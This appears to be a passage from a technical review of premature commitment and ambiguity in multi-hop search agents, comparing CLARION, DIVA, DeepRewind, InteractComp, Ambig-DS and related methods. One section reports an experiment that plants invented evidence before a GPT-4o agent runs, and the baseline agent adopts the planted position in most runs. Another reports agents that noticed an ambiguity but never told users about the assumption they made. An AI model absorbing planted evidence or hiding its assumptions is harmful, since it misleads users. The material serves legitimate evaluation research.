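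Here *h*ₜ is the history of the run up to step *t*, and *B* is the total number of steps allowed. V starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at 0 in a failed run.

Shen and colleagues estimate V by rebuilding the files and other conditions the agent had at that point, letting it continue several times, and testing each result. They start with eight reruns at regular intervals, search for the largest drop in V, and use up to 32 reruns on either side of it. They used an average of 331 reruns per failed run, including some added only to test other ways of locating errors.

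In one run, the agent had to fix a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 5 it read the code for the right class, and it succeeded in 9 of 32 reruns from the end of that step. At step 6 it decided that the fix belonged in a different class and searched for that class's file. It succeeded in 0 of 32 reruns from the end of step 6. The search itself did no harm, but the agent was now following a wrong hypothesis. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand comparisons, though the agent may still have had a small chance of recovering after step 6.

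Four language models read the same trajectory and tried to identify the first mistake. Three chose step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth chose step 49, a test that passed. Across 47 failed runs, the models identified the step where the chance of success fell most in only 7 of 188 answers. The chance of success did not fall at 64 of the 95 distinct steps they chose.

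A human annotator also often chose steps where the agent's chance of success did not drop (5 of the 10 tested). Expert labels such as those in TELBench may therefore mark where an error becomes visible in the text, which can differ from where that chance drops sharply.

The Matplotlib run is not typical. In 17 of the 47 runs, one drop accounted for at least half of the total loss in the chance of success, while in the other 30 the decline was more gradual. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure identified the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time, so the general pattern across runs is more reliable than the step identified in any one run. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through a run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit, often while the agent was only reading code.

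For an ambiguous question, the prefix value depends on what the asker meant. Suppose a model chooses the guitar 20% of the time and otherwise makes no mistakes. If the asker means the guitar, V starts at 0.2 and falls to nearly 0 once the model commits to Ford. If the asker means the car, the same choice raises V from 0.8 to nearly 1. The method measures the harm from a choice, not how firmly the model has made it. To measure firmness, researchers would have to count how many reruns switch to the other reading.

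If the asker means the guitar, a model that always chooses Ford has a V of 0 from the start, so V cannot drop. Shen and colleagues faced a similar limit. They drew failed runs only from the 21 of 150 sampled tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts.

### What each method requires

| Method | What it needs | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between runs | Several complete runs | Whether the runs share a misreading |
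| Token signals (Thoria and colleagues) | One run with token probabilities, plus a classifier trained on right and wrong answers | When a particular run settled |
| Hidden-state similarity (Mehta and Datta) | Several partial runs and access to activations | Whether the shared course is right |
| Prefix values (Shen and colleagues) | Hundreds of reruns, a reproducible environment and a way to check success | What went wrong if the agent always fails |

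Limited access rules out some of these methods for commercial models. When Thoria and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Claude models returned no probabilities. Hidden states are normally available only for models with public weights. Anyone can compare answers or retrieved text across runs, but each run adds to the cost.

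Prefix values are a tool for studying failures afterwards, because calculating them requires a test of success, which a system does not have when it answers a real user. It also requires reconstructing earlier states exactly. Shen and colleagues managed this for 70 of the 94 runs they tried, and live web search would probably make it harder because search results change.

A more direct check for ambiguous questions would compare the readings in the retrieved text with the readings the runs pursue. If a first search returns both Ford and Fender, and all ten runs then search only for Ford, their agreement should not count as evidence against Fender. This check doesn't need token probabilities or hidden states, but it would miss any reading the search did not return.

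## Keeping several readings open or asking the user

When a system cannot tell which reading of a question the user meant, it can research and answer several readings, or it can ask. Covering several readings takes more searches and works only if they include the one the user meant. Asking takes the user's time, and most models ask too rarely, ask about the wrong things, or ask when they already have the information they need.

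### How CLARION works

CLARION is the system that Park and colleagues built alongside the MARCH benchmark. It writes down the readings before it searches, so that no search result can favour one of them first. For the Mustang question, it would work as follows:

1. A planning agent decides whether the question is ambiguous. If it is clear, the question goes to the search stage unchanged.
2. The planner labels the ambiguity as semantic, syntactic or constraint.
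3. It rewrites the question once per reading. One version might ask about the maker of the Mustang car and its trucks, and the other about the maker of the Mustang guitar and its pickups.
4. A second agent alternates reasoning and search, as in ReAct, and gathers evidence for each version.
5. If the evidence fails, the agent can call the planner again to correct or extend the list. This might happen because no page supports a reading or because one hop does not connect to the next.
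6. The agent combines its findings into one reply. After five rounds it must answer with whatever it has.

CLARION listed three readings of the question about the performer of "The Birds and the Bees." For Jewel Akens, the retrieved pages supported both him as the performer and an event in Houston. For Dean Martin, the search returned an event called the Pennsic War, but no page supported Martin as the performer or tied the event to his birthplace, so that reading failed the evidence check. The third reading was an unnamed artist, so CLARION had nothing to search for and asked for the name.

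### CLARION's scores

The table compares CLARION with a version that skips the rewriting step and with the best baseline on each measure.

| Model | Measure | CLARION | Without rewriting | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Strict match | 38.7% | 25.1% | 28.8% (DIVA) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Strict match | 29.1% | 24.1% | 23.2% (one search, chain of thought) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Strict match | 31.5% | 23.6% | 23.2% (ReAct) |
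| Qwen3-235B | F1 | 28.4 | 25.6 | 26.6 (one search, chain of thought) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | F1 | 26.3 | 22.5 | 28.6 (one search) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | F1 | 27.0 | 23.0 | 25.0 (one search) |

CLARION beat the best baseline by 6 to 10 points on strict match. Park and colleagues write that it outperformed every baseline on every metric, but with Gemini, a single search with the original question scored higher on F1 (28.63 against 26.30). With the other two models, CLARION led on F1 by only about two points. A reply gets credit on strict match if a reference answer appears anywhere in it, so replies that mention more candidates may have an advantage.

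Without rewriting, CLARION scored 5 to 14 points lower on strict match, close to the baselines. Also removing the detection step changed the score by about two points or less. Nearly all of the advantage therefore comes from giving the search agent separate questions.

A simpler system might gain some of the same advantage from one extra instruction to cover every reading of the question. Park and colleagues do not print the baselines' prompts, so readers cannot check whether those systems were given this instruction. The paper describes such an instruction for CLARION's search agent, but the agent's printed prompt does not contain it. The agent does receive two rewritten questions, which strongly suggests that the reply needs two answers. A fairer test would tell a plain retrieval system that the question may have two meanings and that it should answer both.

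The planner's prompt also calls for exactly two rewrites, and every MARCH question has exactly two reference answers. This probably helps CLARION, but it cannot fully explain the results. CLARION also had the best average on ASQA, where questions have two to six readings, with a strict match of 91.2% compared with 82.3% for ReAct.

Even CLARION's best score is below 50%, a level that a system could reach without ever covering both readings. Park and colleagues print three of its failures. CLARION gave a single answer in all three, so a system with an explicit planning step can still settle on one reading. One failure was the reply naming Mario Andretti for the IndyCar question. In another, the question involved a city bordering an unnamed place, and CLARION answered "Stockton" when the reference answers were based on Brooklyn and Traverse City.

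The extra work also takes time. CLARION averaged 9.0 seconds per question with Qwen3, compared with 3.8 for ReAct and 0.7 for a single search. With Gemini, the difference between CLARION and ReAct was only 0.3 seconds.

### Earlier systems for ambiguous questions

CLARION draws on earlier systems that handled ambiguous single-hop questions. *Tree of Clarifications* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses retrieved passages to find readings step by step. For "What country has the most medals in Olympic history?", a first round might separate gold medals from silver and bronze, and a second might separate the Summer and Winter Games. Each clarified question becomes a node in a tree, and the system reranks the passages for each node before expanding further. It stops at ten valid nodes or a maximum depth, which keeps the total below 20 model calls per question.

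The system then removes readings that have drifted from the original question. If asked who will host the 2022 World Cup, for example, it might produce a correct question and answer about the 2018 host, which it would then discard. This pruning cut the number of clarified questions from 12,838 to 4,239 and raised the F1 of their answers from 40.9 to 59.3. The tree itself contributed less than retrieval. On ASQA, drawing readings from retrieved passages raised GPT-3's F1 from 24.2 to 31.1. Adding the tree raised it to 32.4, and pruning raised it to 33.7. Kim and colleagues suggested that the method might suit multi-hop questions but did not test it on them.

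DIVA, from *Diversify-verify-adapt* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2024), is a faster alternative to the tree. A model identifies the ambiguous part of the question and writes out likely readings. DIVA then selects passages for each reading and checks how many readings the passages cover. If they cover none, DIVA ignores the passages and answers from the model's memory. With GPT-4 on ASQA, DIVA scored 42.0 on F1 and took 27 seconds per question. The tree scored 41.8 in 53 seconds, and ordinary retrieval scored 39.6 in 19 seconds.

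In the same experiments, a list of readings improved retrieval only modestly. Ordinary retrieval found passages covering all the known answers for only 34.6% of the questions. On a similar measure, limited to the top five passages, DIVA raised coverage from 35.2% to 37.0%. Coverage reached only 41.5% even when In and colleagues supplied the correct readings from the dataset. Most of the missing evidence was therefore hard to retrieve even with the correct readings.

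DIVA also ranks passages by their average similarity to all the listed readings, which may hurt its performance on multi-hop questions. A page about guitar pickups resembles only one reading of the Mustang question, so a vaguer page about Mustangs in general could outrank it. This may be one reason DIVA did worse than a single search on MARCH with two of the three models.

A list written from memory can also include readings that the available documents do not cover. *Agentic Verification for Ambiguous Query Disambiguation* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What is HP?" A model may list Hewlett-Packard, horsepower and Harry Potter, even when it is searching a company's internal documents that never mention Harry Potter. The paper's system, VERDICT, runs one broad search before listing any readings. A model then reads each of 20 passages separately and writes the reading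 that the passage answers, if any. VERDICT groups similar results and keeps one from each group. On ASQA, its score for readings backed by a passage was on average 23% higher than that of the strongest alternative.

VERDICT would need changes for multi-hop questions because it discards any passage that cannot answer the question. A page stating that Fender makes the Mustang guitar does not name a best-selling pickup, so VERDICT would drop it, even though it reveals the second reading. Applying the method to each sub-question would avoid this. Pages about Ford and Fender both answer "Who makes the Mustang?", so VERDICT would keep both at the first hop.

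### What a list made at the start can miss

Listing readings in advance works best when the ambiguous words are in the question. A planner has both "Mustang" and "pickup" before any search, and a model with knowledge of the guitar can write out the Fender branch in full.

The Colorado orogeny question is harder because it does not mention the High Plains. A model that lists possible readings before searching could include the two readings of "High Plains" only if it already knew the answer to the earlier hops.

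CLARION can add readings later, but it replans when the evidence looks inadequate. A search for the elevation of the American High Plains returns a sensible range, so nothing prompts the agent to call the planner. To catch latent ambiguity more reliably, a system would have to check for ambiguity again after each hop, on every branch it kept, even when the search went well.

### The cost of branching

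Suppose each of *k* hops has *m* readings, and the system runs one search per reading at each hop. The total number of searches is then:

searches = m + m² + … + mᵏ

If the system keeps two readings open at each of two hops, it runs two searches at the first hop and four at the second, for a total of six, compared with two if it follows a single reading. Keeping both readings open takes 14 searches for three hops and 30 for four.

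CLARION cannot run six searches in its five rounds if each round allows one search. This limit seems to have mattered little on MARCH, since raising it to seven rounds increased Qwen3's strict match only from 38.73% to 38.81%. Perhaps few runs found a second ambiguity that needed more searches.

The Mustang question needs fewer than six searches because only two of its four combinations make sense. One search for the maker of the Mustang could return both companies, and one more search for each company would complete the two branches. That makes three searches, or four if the system has to look up each maker separately.

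A system can also limit the number of branches it keeps. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) gives the number of open branches after *t* steps as the smaller of *mᵗ* and a fixed limit *B*. With two readings per hop and a limit of two branches, a four-hop question takes 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 searches, compared with 30 without the limit. This helps only if the system keeps the correct reading, and a ranking that favours famous names would drop the rarer reading first.

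### Branching during the search

Beam search keeps several partial solutions and extends the best ones. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to chains of documents. At each hop, the retriever picks a phrase from the latest document in a chain, searches for it and adds several of the results, each forming a new chain. A chain's score depends on how well it matches the original question, which parts of the question it has not yet addressed and whether its documents contain the chosen phrases. Because the scores accumulate, a chain can stay among the best despite one weak step.

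However, several chains can follow the same reading. Five chains about Ford would fill a beam of five, and the scoring gives no bonus for keeping one about Fender. To protect against early commitment, the system would have to reserve space for each reading and compare chains only with others that follow the same reading.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a system that compares the reasoning of several agents at the points where they diverge. It can keep more than one branch after such a point, which protects against an early mistake by the auditing model. If the surviving branches give different answers, the auditor chooses among them in the final step. This suits a mathematics problem with one solution, but for an ambiguous question it would discard a valid answer.

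Other researchers use branching to train models. In *SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a training run branches when a search result makes the correct answer much more likely. The score for a result is:

gain = ln P(answer | history, result) − ln P(answer | history)

If a result raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.1. A high gain starts a new branch, and a low gain triggers a hint to reconsider and search for what is missing. Calculating the gain requires the correct answer, so it is available only in training. If the training data list only "F-Series" as the answer to the Mustang question, a page about Fender will probably have a low gain, and the hint will steer the model away from a valid reading.

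A written record of open work is a less demanding safeguard. The system in *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) keeps a register of sub-questions, each marked as pending, active, resolved or retired, and must give a reason to retire one. The register has no entries for readings, but adding one for each reading would be a small change. The system would then have to state its reason for dropping Fender, and a person or another model could check that reason.

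### What InteractComp measures

A model that asks the user doesn't have to pursue several readings at once, provided its question distinguishes between them. Deng and colleagues tested this in InteractComp, whose questions fit both a little-known target and a more famous alternative. One question describes a team sport in which players take turns striking a projectile at over 100 miles per hour while opponents try to intercept it. The famous alternative is baseball, but the correct answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport played with a puck.

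When all 17 models could both search and ask, DeepSeek-R1 scored 13.1%, close behind GPT-5. The other scores ranged from 11.7% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 6.5% for Kimi K2. GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Grok 4, Qwen2.5-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao 1.6 were among the models in between. Eight models were also tested under other conditions.

| Model | Search only | Asking only | Search and asking | Missing details supplied |
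|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.5% | 25.2% | 13.7% | 67.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.8% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.3% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 12.4% | 10.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 6.7% | 14.3% | 7.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 40.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 7.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 53.4% |

Supplying the missing details raised GPT-5's accuracy from 13.7% to 67.9%. The often-quoted gap between 13.7% and 71.5% is between two different models.

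No model did better with both search and asking than with asking alone, and GPT-5 did much worse. The models may have asked fewer questions when they could search, since a search about baseball returns many matching pages and gives the model a reason to stop. Deng and colleagues do not report how often the models asked when they had no search tool, so this explanation is untested.

The prompt stressed that most questions have hidden complexities and told the models to identify all the missing information before answering. It also told them not to ask the user to confirm a candidate by name. This rules out the most natural clarifying question, such as "Do you mean baseball?", and makes the test harder than an ordinary conversation. When the simulated user could reply freely instead of only with "yes", "no" or "I don't know", GPT-5's accuracy rose to 25.7%, still far below the 67.9% it reached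 when given the missing details.

### Making models ask

Deng and colleagues then required four models to ask a minimum number of questions, from two to ten, on a sample of 50 tasks. The table compares the ten-question minimum with ten rounds in which the models could choose whether to ask.

| Model | Free to choose | Required to ask |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8% | 24% |
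| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 2% |

GPT-5 gained the most, and GPT-4o-mini did not benefit. GPT-4o-mini's drop was only three tasks out of 50, but the difference between the two models is consistent with their behaviour elsewhere. When free to choose, GPT-4o-mini asked questions in 74% of its turns. On a 50-task sample, it asked 2.4 times as many questions as GPT-5, but only 21.5% of them were useful, compared with 38.1% of GPT-5's.

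An analysis of failed runs found the same difference between asking too little and asking badly. In 70.5% of GPT-5's failures, the model answered after little or no interaction. In 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, the model searched and asked questions but still settled on the wrong candidate. Asking does not prevent premature commitment if every question assumes the reading the model already favours. In one run on the Hornussen question, for example, the agent asked the user four questions and ran three searches, all about features of hockey such as pucks, sticks and ice, and then answered "ice hockey".

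### Justified and needless questions

InteractComp contains only ambiguous questions, so a model would lose no marks for asking about everything. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) measures needless questions by pairing each ambiguous task with a clear version. Its tasks come from data science and are not multi-hop. In 51 of them, the ambiguous version hides which column of a table the agent should predict, and in 61 it hides how the grader will score the result.

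One task is to forecast bicycle rentals. The ambiguous version renames the column of rental counts "val_1" and adds a second column, "val_2", that is an equally plausible target. Gemini 3 Flash guessed that the two columns were separate groups of riders and predicted their sum, which was not the requested target. The five agents tested worked towards a wrong target in 39% to 63% of runs like this when they could not ask questions. When they could ask one question and received a truthful answer, the rate fell to between 2% and 24%.

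Stoisser and colleagues tried two prompts. In the permissive prompt, they told the agent that it could ask one question. In the conservative prompt, they added that it should ask only if it could not solve the task from the information provided, and that unnecessary questions carried a penalty. The table shows how often three of the agents asked.

| Agent and hidden detail | Permissive: ambiguous tasks | Permissive: clear tasks | Conservative: ambiguous tasks | Conservative: clear tasks |
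|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, target | 98% | 51% | 94% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, scoring | 100% | 33% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, target | 94% | 65% | 33% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4, scoring | 100% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, target | 100% | 100% | 67% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, scoring | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

For most agents, the prompt that produced more justified questions also produced many more needless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about every task under the permissive prompt, so its questions did not indicate whether a task was ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception on target tasks, where the conservative prompt eliminated needless questions and hardly affected justified ones. The trade-off is therefore avoidable, but changing the prompt did not remove it for any agent on both kinds of task.

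Some agents noticed the ambiguity but did not tell the user about it. Gemini 3 Flash mentioned it in its reasoning or code in 64% of the target runs where it could not ask the user. None of its final replies presented the choice as an assumption that the user could correct, and no agent did so in more than 4% of runs.

### A rule for choosing

Stoisser and colleagues' ideal agent asks whenever more than one interpretation is plausible. That makes scoring simple, but in ordinary use a remote possibility may not justify an interruption. A more practical rule compares expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the asker meant the leading reading, *L* the cost of answering the wrong one, *c* the cost of a question and *d* the extra cost of covering the other readings:

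- committing costs (1 − p) × L;
- asking costs c;
- covering several readings costs d.

The best choice is the one with the smallest downside. This assumes that the asker has one reading in mind, that asking them would reveal it, and that covering the readings would produce the right answer. If the asker wants every valid answer, the system should cover all the readings, however likely the leading one is.

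Suppose the Ford reading of the Mustang question has a probability of 0.8, as in the earlier example with two readings. A wrong answer would waste 20 minutes of the asker's time, answering a clarifying question would take one minute, and waiting for and reading a second answer would take two. Committing to Ford would waste 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes on average, so the system should ask. It should commit only if the probability of Ford is above 0.95, where the average loss falls below one minute. If the asker has left for an hour and cannot reply, the system should cover both readings. If a wrong answer would waste only three minutes, the average loss from committing is 0.6 minutes, so the system should commit.

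Imperfect questions and searches change the result. Let *a* be the probability that a question settles the matter and *g* the probability that covering several readings finds the right answer when the leading reading is wrong. If the system otherwise falls back on the leading reading, the costs become:

asking = c + (1 − a)(1 − p)L

covering = d + (1 − g)(1 − p)L

With *a* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.7, asking takes 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4 minutes and covering takes 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2, so covering is now slightly better. A model that asks poor questions should therefore ask less often, even when the user's question is ambiguous.

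Stating the assumption can reduce the time lost when a model commits to the wrong reading. If the reply begins by stating the assumption that "Mustang" means the car, a user who meant the guitar will notice at once. If this reduces the time lost to an error from 20 minutes to four, committing would lose 0.8 minutes on average, less than asking would.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. A model that gives Ford a probability of 0.99 when the true figure is 0.8 will calculate an expected loss of 0.2 minutes and answer immediately, although the real expected loss is four minutes. InteractComp suggests that such errors can be large. GPT-5's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 69 percentage points, although the benchmark's misleading questions make this an extreme case.

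A wrong bridge entity wastes every later search, so there is reason to ask early. But one search in the asker's own words may make a clarifying question unnecessary, either because the guitar branch finds nothing or because both branches give the same answer. For latent ambiguity, a system has to apply the rule again at each hop. In the High Plains example, it could first do so after the search that returned two regions.

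## Revising a choice when new evidence arrives

Suppose a model has answered the Mustang question with Ford's F-Series, and the user then mentions that they play the guitar. To revise its answer, the model has to detect that this remark conflicts with what it has written and trace the conflict to its choice of Ford at the first hop. It then has to withdraw both Ford and the F-Series, but it should keep anything that did not depend on that choice, such as a search result about Fender.

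### Truth maintenance

In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described the truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief with the reasons for it. When an assumption changes, the program uses these records to find and revise the beliefs that depended on it. If "F-Series" depends on "Ford", and "Ford" depends on "Mustang means the car", then withdrawing the assumption about the car removes the support for the other two. A chain of thought may contain the same statements, but it has no separate record of which ones depend on which. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) therefore proposes that agents store the source and reason behind each claim.

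Even a complete record may not show which belief is wrong. Almeida and Casals (2026) give an example in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of this field. John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots. It follows that Massaguassú is in Portugal. If it turns out to be in Brazil, at least one of the first three statements is wrong, but we can't tell which by logic alone.

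Almeida and Casals also distinguish three ways to change a set of beliefs, and an ambiguous question can call for any of them:

- Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing. If the asker wants every valid answer, a page about Fender calls for expansion, because the F-Series is still correct.
- Contraction removes a belief. If the asker says only that they did not mean the car, the model should drop Ford before it knows what to put in its place.
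- Revision adds a belief and removes those that conflict with it. If the asker meant the guitar, Fender should replace Ford.

When a reason for a choice is withdrawn, language models often abandon the choice even if another reason still supports it. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate who had priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody did. Every model correctly chose the candidate with priority. The user then withdrew the priority and asked again. The models were right 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score and the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when the first candidate also had the highest score and the answer should stay the same.

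The 93.1% figure probably overstates how well the models reconsidered. A model that wrongly assumed the first candidate was disqualified and picked the best of the others would get all of those cases right. Some of the models' written reasoning contained this mistake. A short chain of thought raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% in the cases where the answer should stay the same. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by 8.6 points on this task, but by only 3.2 points on average across four datasets.

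A model can make the same mistake with ambiguous questions. If it chose Ford because the asker had mentioned trucks, and the asker then says to ignore that remark, Ford may still be the best reading.

### How DeepRewind works

*DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to agents that search the web and write reports. It extends an existing agent, Open Deep Research, without changing how that agent searches or writes. DeepRewind stores the agent's work as a graph. The nodes are sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, assumptions, commitments, plan steps and passages of the draft. The links show which nodes support, contradict or depend on others.

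Before the agent accepts a commitment, GPT-4o predicts how it would change the graph. The system then uses four scores from 0 to 1:

- narrowing (κ), how much the commitment reduces uncertainty between competing hypotheses;
- information loss (λ), the share of the evidence about the claim that contradicts it;
- recovery cost (γ), how much later work the agent would have to withdraw or redo;
- trigger coverage (TC), how likely later research is to expose a contradiction.

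It combines them into a measure of risk:

risk = (κ + λ + γ) / 3 × (1 − TC)

The agent may commit if the risk is at most 0.35 and the evidence is not closely divided. Otherwise it can look for more evidence or keep several hypotheses open.

For the Mustang question, suppose Ford has a probability of 0.8 and committing would raise it to 0.99, which gives a narrowing score of 0.64. If a quarter of the evidence favours Fender, information loss is 0.25. If two later steps would depend on the choice, recovery cost is 0.30. These three values average 0.40. With trigger coverage at its default of 0.5, the risk is 0.20 and the agent commits to Ford.

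The system would block the commitment only if trigger coverage were below about 0.12. A value that low would be reasonable if every later search were about Ford, but GPT-4o would have to predict that. If the first search returned nothing about Fender, information loss would be zero, the average would fall to 0.31, and the agent would commit regardless of trigger coverage.

After DeepRewind commits to a claim, it checks each new piece of evidence. It starts a rollback if a reliable source clearly contradicts the claim and the system's belief in it has fallen below 0.5. The rollback withdraws the commitment and any justification that served only that commitment. It marks dependent plans and draft passages as out of date and keeps findings that have other support. This requires no further language model calls.

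Belief in a claim rises with the total weight of supporting evidence and falls with the weight of contradicting evidence. If the graph counted every F-Series page from a retrieval loop as support for the Ford reading, one page about Fender might not outweigh them.

### Planted evidence and starting beliefs

Abaskohi and colleagues tested DeepRewind with four models on two benchmarks of 100 research tasks each. Recall, the share of expected findings that appeared in the report, rose by 3.6 points on average, and precision rose by 3.1. GPT-5.4's recall on DRBench, one of the two benchmarks, rose from 36.5% to 40.3%. Runs took 14% longer.

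To see how early evidence affects an agent, researchers planted invented evidence before GPT-4o began its research. The evidence supported a proposition about the question, contradicted it, or concerned a side issue. They then counted the runs in which the agent either did not adopt the planted position or found independent support for it on the web.

| Planted evidence | Runs that resisted, baseline | Runs that resisted, DeepRewind | DRBench recall, baseline | DRBench recall, DeepRewind |
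|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Supporting | 43.8% | 72.4% | 14.6% | 18.8% |
| Contradicting | 38.2% | 76.0% | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Distracting | 61.2% | 83.4% | 15.3% | 19.0% |

The baseline agent adopted the planted position in more than half of the runs with supporting or contradicting evidence, compared with about a quarter for DeepRewind.

A second experiment varied the belief the agent started from. In the standard condition, the agent started from a single proposition that a model wrote from the question. In the other two, a model ranked five competing beliefs by plausibility, and the agent started from the first-ranked belief in one condition and the last-ranked in the other. The middle columns show how often later evidence in the same run invalidated a commitment the agent had accepted.

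| Starting belief | Commitments later invalidated, baseline | Commitments later invalidated, DeepRewind | DRBench recall, baseline | DRBench recall, DeepRewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.7% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Most plausible | 24.0% | 8.5% | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| Least plausible | 46.4% | 20.2% | 12.9% | 17.9% |

A poor starting belief lowered recall in both systems compared with the standard condition, by 3.3 points for the baseline and 1.7 for DeepRewind. The paper's headline figure, a 59.1% reduction in premature commitments, matches the average over these three conditions, all of which used GPT-4o.

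The measure of premature commitment has a serious gap for ambiguous questions, because it counts a commitment as premature only if the agent later finds strong evidence against it in the same run. An agent that chose Ford and never searched for anything else would find no such evidence, so its commitment would not be counted as premature even if the asker meant the guitar.

Recall is also a better measure than the invalidation rate of how much each part of DeepRewind contributes. The invalidation rate counts every invalidated commitment, whether or not the agent repaired it, so rollback could hardly have lowered it. With rollback alone, 31.2% of commitments were later invalidated, compared with 31.7% for the baseline. On DRBench, the pre-commitment test improved recall more than rollback did. Rollback alone raised recall from 16.2% to 17.8%, the pre-commitment test alone raised it to 19.0%,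 and the two together raised it to 19.6%.

Abaskohi and colleagues did not check the predictions of reversibility directly, because neither benchmark records what would have happened after a different choice. They describe an experiment that would test revision most directly, in which evidence first favours one hypothesis and then switches to another, but they report no separate results for it. In some failed runs, they found that rollback left outdated work in place because the graph had missed a dependency. Reliable but incomplete evidence, such as a set of accurate pages about Ford, could also make a commitment look safe too early.

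### Scoring steps, backtracking and looking for counterevidence

Three other systems try to correct reasoning that has gone wrong. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) trains a model to prefer sound steps over flawed ones. *KG-Reasoner* (Wang and Yu, 2026) lets a model return to an earlier point when a path fails. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses separate agents to look for evidence against each candidate answer. The table shows how much each method added. The systems use different models and tests, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

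| System | What prompts a correction | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-Step, average of five datasets | A scorer marks a step as flawed during training | 32.7% | 34.5% |
| KG-Reasoner, complex web questions | The model judges that a path has failed | 75.3% | 78.1% |
| FALCA, before training | Another agent finds counterevidence | 51.8 | 55.5 |
| FALCA, after training | Another agent finds counterevidence | 52.8 | 64.7 |

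Ordinary training rewards only the final answer, so it can reinforce reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. PRO-Step's scorer rates a step on both its logic and its support in the retrieved documents. Kim, Lee and Kim used these scores to compare alternative next steps from the same point, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to favour the better ones. The trained model answers without the scorer. Among its correct answers, 26.8% contained a flawed earlier step, compared with 40.3% for a version trained without the scorer. The model used to identify these flaws had also labelled the scorer's training data, which probably biases the comparison in PRO-Step's favour.

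In one example from the PRO-Step paper, another system confused the film director Vernon Sewell with a John Sewell, so its answer was about the wrong man. PRO-Step's scorer flagged the mismatch, and the search continued until it found the right evidence. This check works because the question contains the correct name. But the scorer, like the reward model discussed earlier, would accept "Ford makes the Mustang".

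The gains also depended on the dataset. On MuSiQue, the scorer raised accuracy only from 12.3% to 12.5%. Kim, Lee and Kim separately examined runs where the first search missed the needed passage and a later one found it. In those runs, PRO-Step answered 52.8% of questions correctly on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 47.4% for Search-R1, a system trained on final answers alone. On MuSiQue, the figures were 38.5% and 38.4%. These comparisons leave out runs that never found the passage, so they don't show how often either system recovers from a failed first search.

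An attempt to use the scorer's comments more directly failed. For 1,456 questions that the model had got wrong, the researchers showed an untrained version of it the scorer's explanation, had it continue from the last sound step, and added the new attempts to the training data. The model's accuracy at telling good steps from bad ones in training rose from 81% to 91%, but its average score on the five datasets fell from 34.5% to 23.8%. The new attempts often discussed the feedback, which the model does not receive in normal use. Training on such text can therefore reduce performance, though feedback might still help a model while it is answering.

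KG-Reasoner searches a knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by named relations. The model looks up an entity, receives the facts linked to it and picks the next one to explore. If it decides a choice was wrong, it calls the search tool again with a backtracking option. The tool returns to the previous entity and tries another link, going back further if none is suitable. To teach the model when to backtrack, Wang and Yu inserted errors into correct chains of reasoning and trained it on the corrections.

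Backtracking produced a fairly small gain of 1.2 to 4.4 points across two models and four datasets. Keeping all the reasoning in one continuous process, instead of calling the model separately at each hop, produced a larger gain of 7 to 13 points.

KG-Reasoner's backtracking also cannot resolve the Mustang question, because the system receives the starting entity along with the question and cannot backtrack past it. Someone must already have specified whether "Mustang" means the car or the guitar.

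FALCA checks for problems even when a path seems to be going well. A searcher gathers evidence and proposes candidate answers. At regular points, it passes each candidate to a separate falsifier agent, which looks for evidence against the candidate before looking for evidence in favour. The falsifier reports whether the candidate should be rejected, has survived or remains uncertain, and the searcher uses the report to plan its next searches. Each falsifier works in its own context, so it receives a summary of the searcher's history rather than the full history.

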